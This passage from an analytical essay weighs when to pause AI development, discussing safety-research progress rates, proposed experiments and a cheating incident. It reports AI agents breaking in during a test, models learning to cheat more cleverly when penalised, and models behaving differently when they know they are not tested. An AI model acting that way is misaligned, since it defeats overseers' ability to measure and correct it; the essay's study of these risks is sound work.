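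That is probably too big a jump, because it assumes that a break-in like this one is no more likely than a catastrophe. A planner who counts the incident as a fail should also count the runs that went well as passes. The two missing escalations also matter, because they could be small steps for a more capable system, or they could be what separates a cheating agent from a dangerous one. Christiano and Amodei both read them as small steps, which may well be right, but they are extrapolating from the incident.

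### How fast safety research works

The evidence on the rate of progress is weaker than the evidence on risk, because nobody has measured that rate. The reference case assumes 10 percent a year for convenience, and the much faster rate in Gan's scenario is based on the AI Futures Project's guess.

Amodei argues that the rate has risen. He says earlier models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception, so studying their alignment was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He therefore thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This resembles Bostrom's safety windfall, except that it comes before anyone has built AGI. If he is right, a pause now is worth far more than the one critics asked for in 2023.

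Researchers can probably study cheating better in a system that cheats, but that doesn't guarantee they will find a fix. Christiano reports that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he doesn't think any of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. A fix that hides bad behaviour would improve test results while the real risk stayed the same or rose.

The only published trend in a company's own assessment shows risk rising. The Indian Express reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low". This does not show that safety research failed, because the models had also become more capable. In the formula, greater capability was raising p0 while research was lowering it, and a single rating gives only the net result.

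Separating the two effects would take a different kind of study, in which researchers keep one model's capabilities fixed, apply a year's new safety methods to it, and compare how often it misbehaves before and after. Measuring the change would be statistically easy, since about 6,000 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a one-tenth drop in misbehavior, from 20 percent of runs to 18 percent.

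It is hard to know what such a result implies for the risk of catastrophe. Misbehaviour that researchers can provoke thousands of times in a laboratory is by definition not the catastrophic kind. Cutting it by a tenth might cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, by more, or not at all if the dangerous cases are those where a model knows it is not being tested. A study of one model also doesn't show whether the same methods will work on the next one.

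Similar caution applies to AI systems that do safety research. Companies hope these systems will speed up the work, although Lifland calls their plans nebulous. An experiment could show that AI systems complete more research tasks per month, which would be evidence about the amount of research but would not measure the fall in risk. If AI labour had the same diminishing returns as computing power has in Gan's scenario, ten times as much research would raise the reference rate of progress from 10 percent a year to about 20 percent and shorten the best pause from 9.4 years to about 7.2.

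If Wei Dai is right to worry about work that only human judgment can check, a result on tasks with clear scores would also overstate the speed-up on the tasks that matter most for launch.

A planner for people alive today does not need a precise figure for yearly progress. At an initial risk of 50 percent, learning whether progress is above or below about 2 percent a year would be more useful than learning whether it is 5 or 15 percent, because only the first could change the choice between pausing and launching. A planner for humanity would pause in any of these cases, but would want the study to learn whether to prepare for a pause of two decades or more than ten decades.
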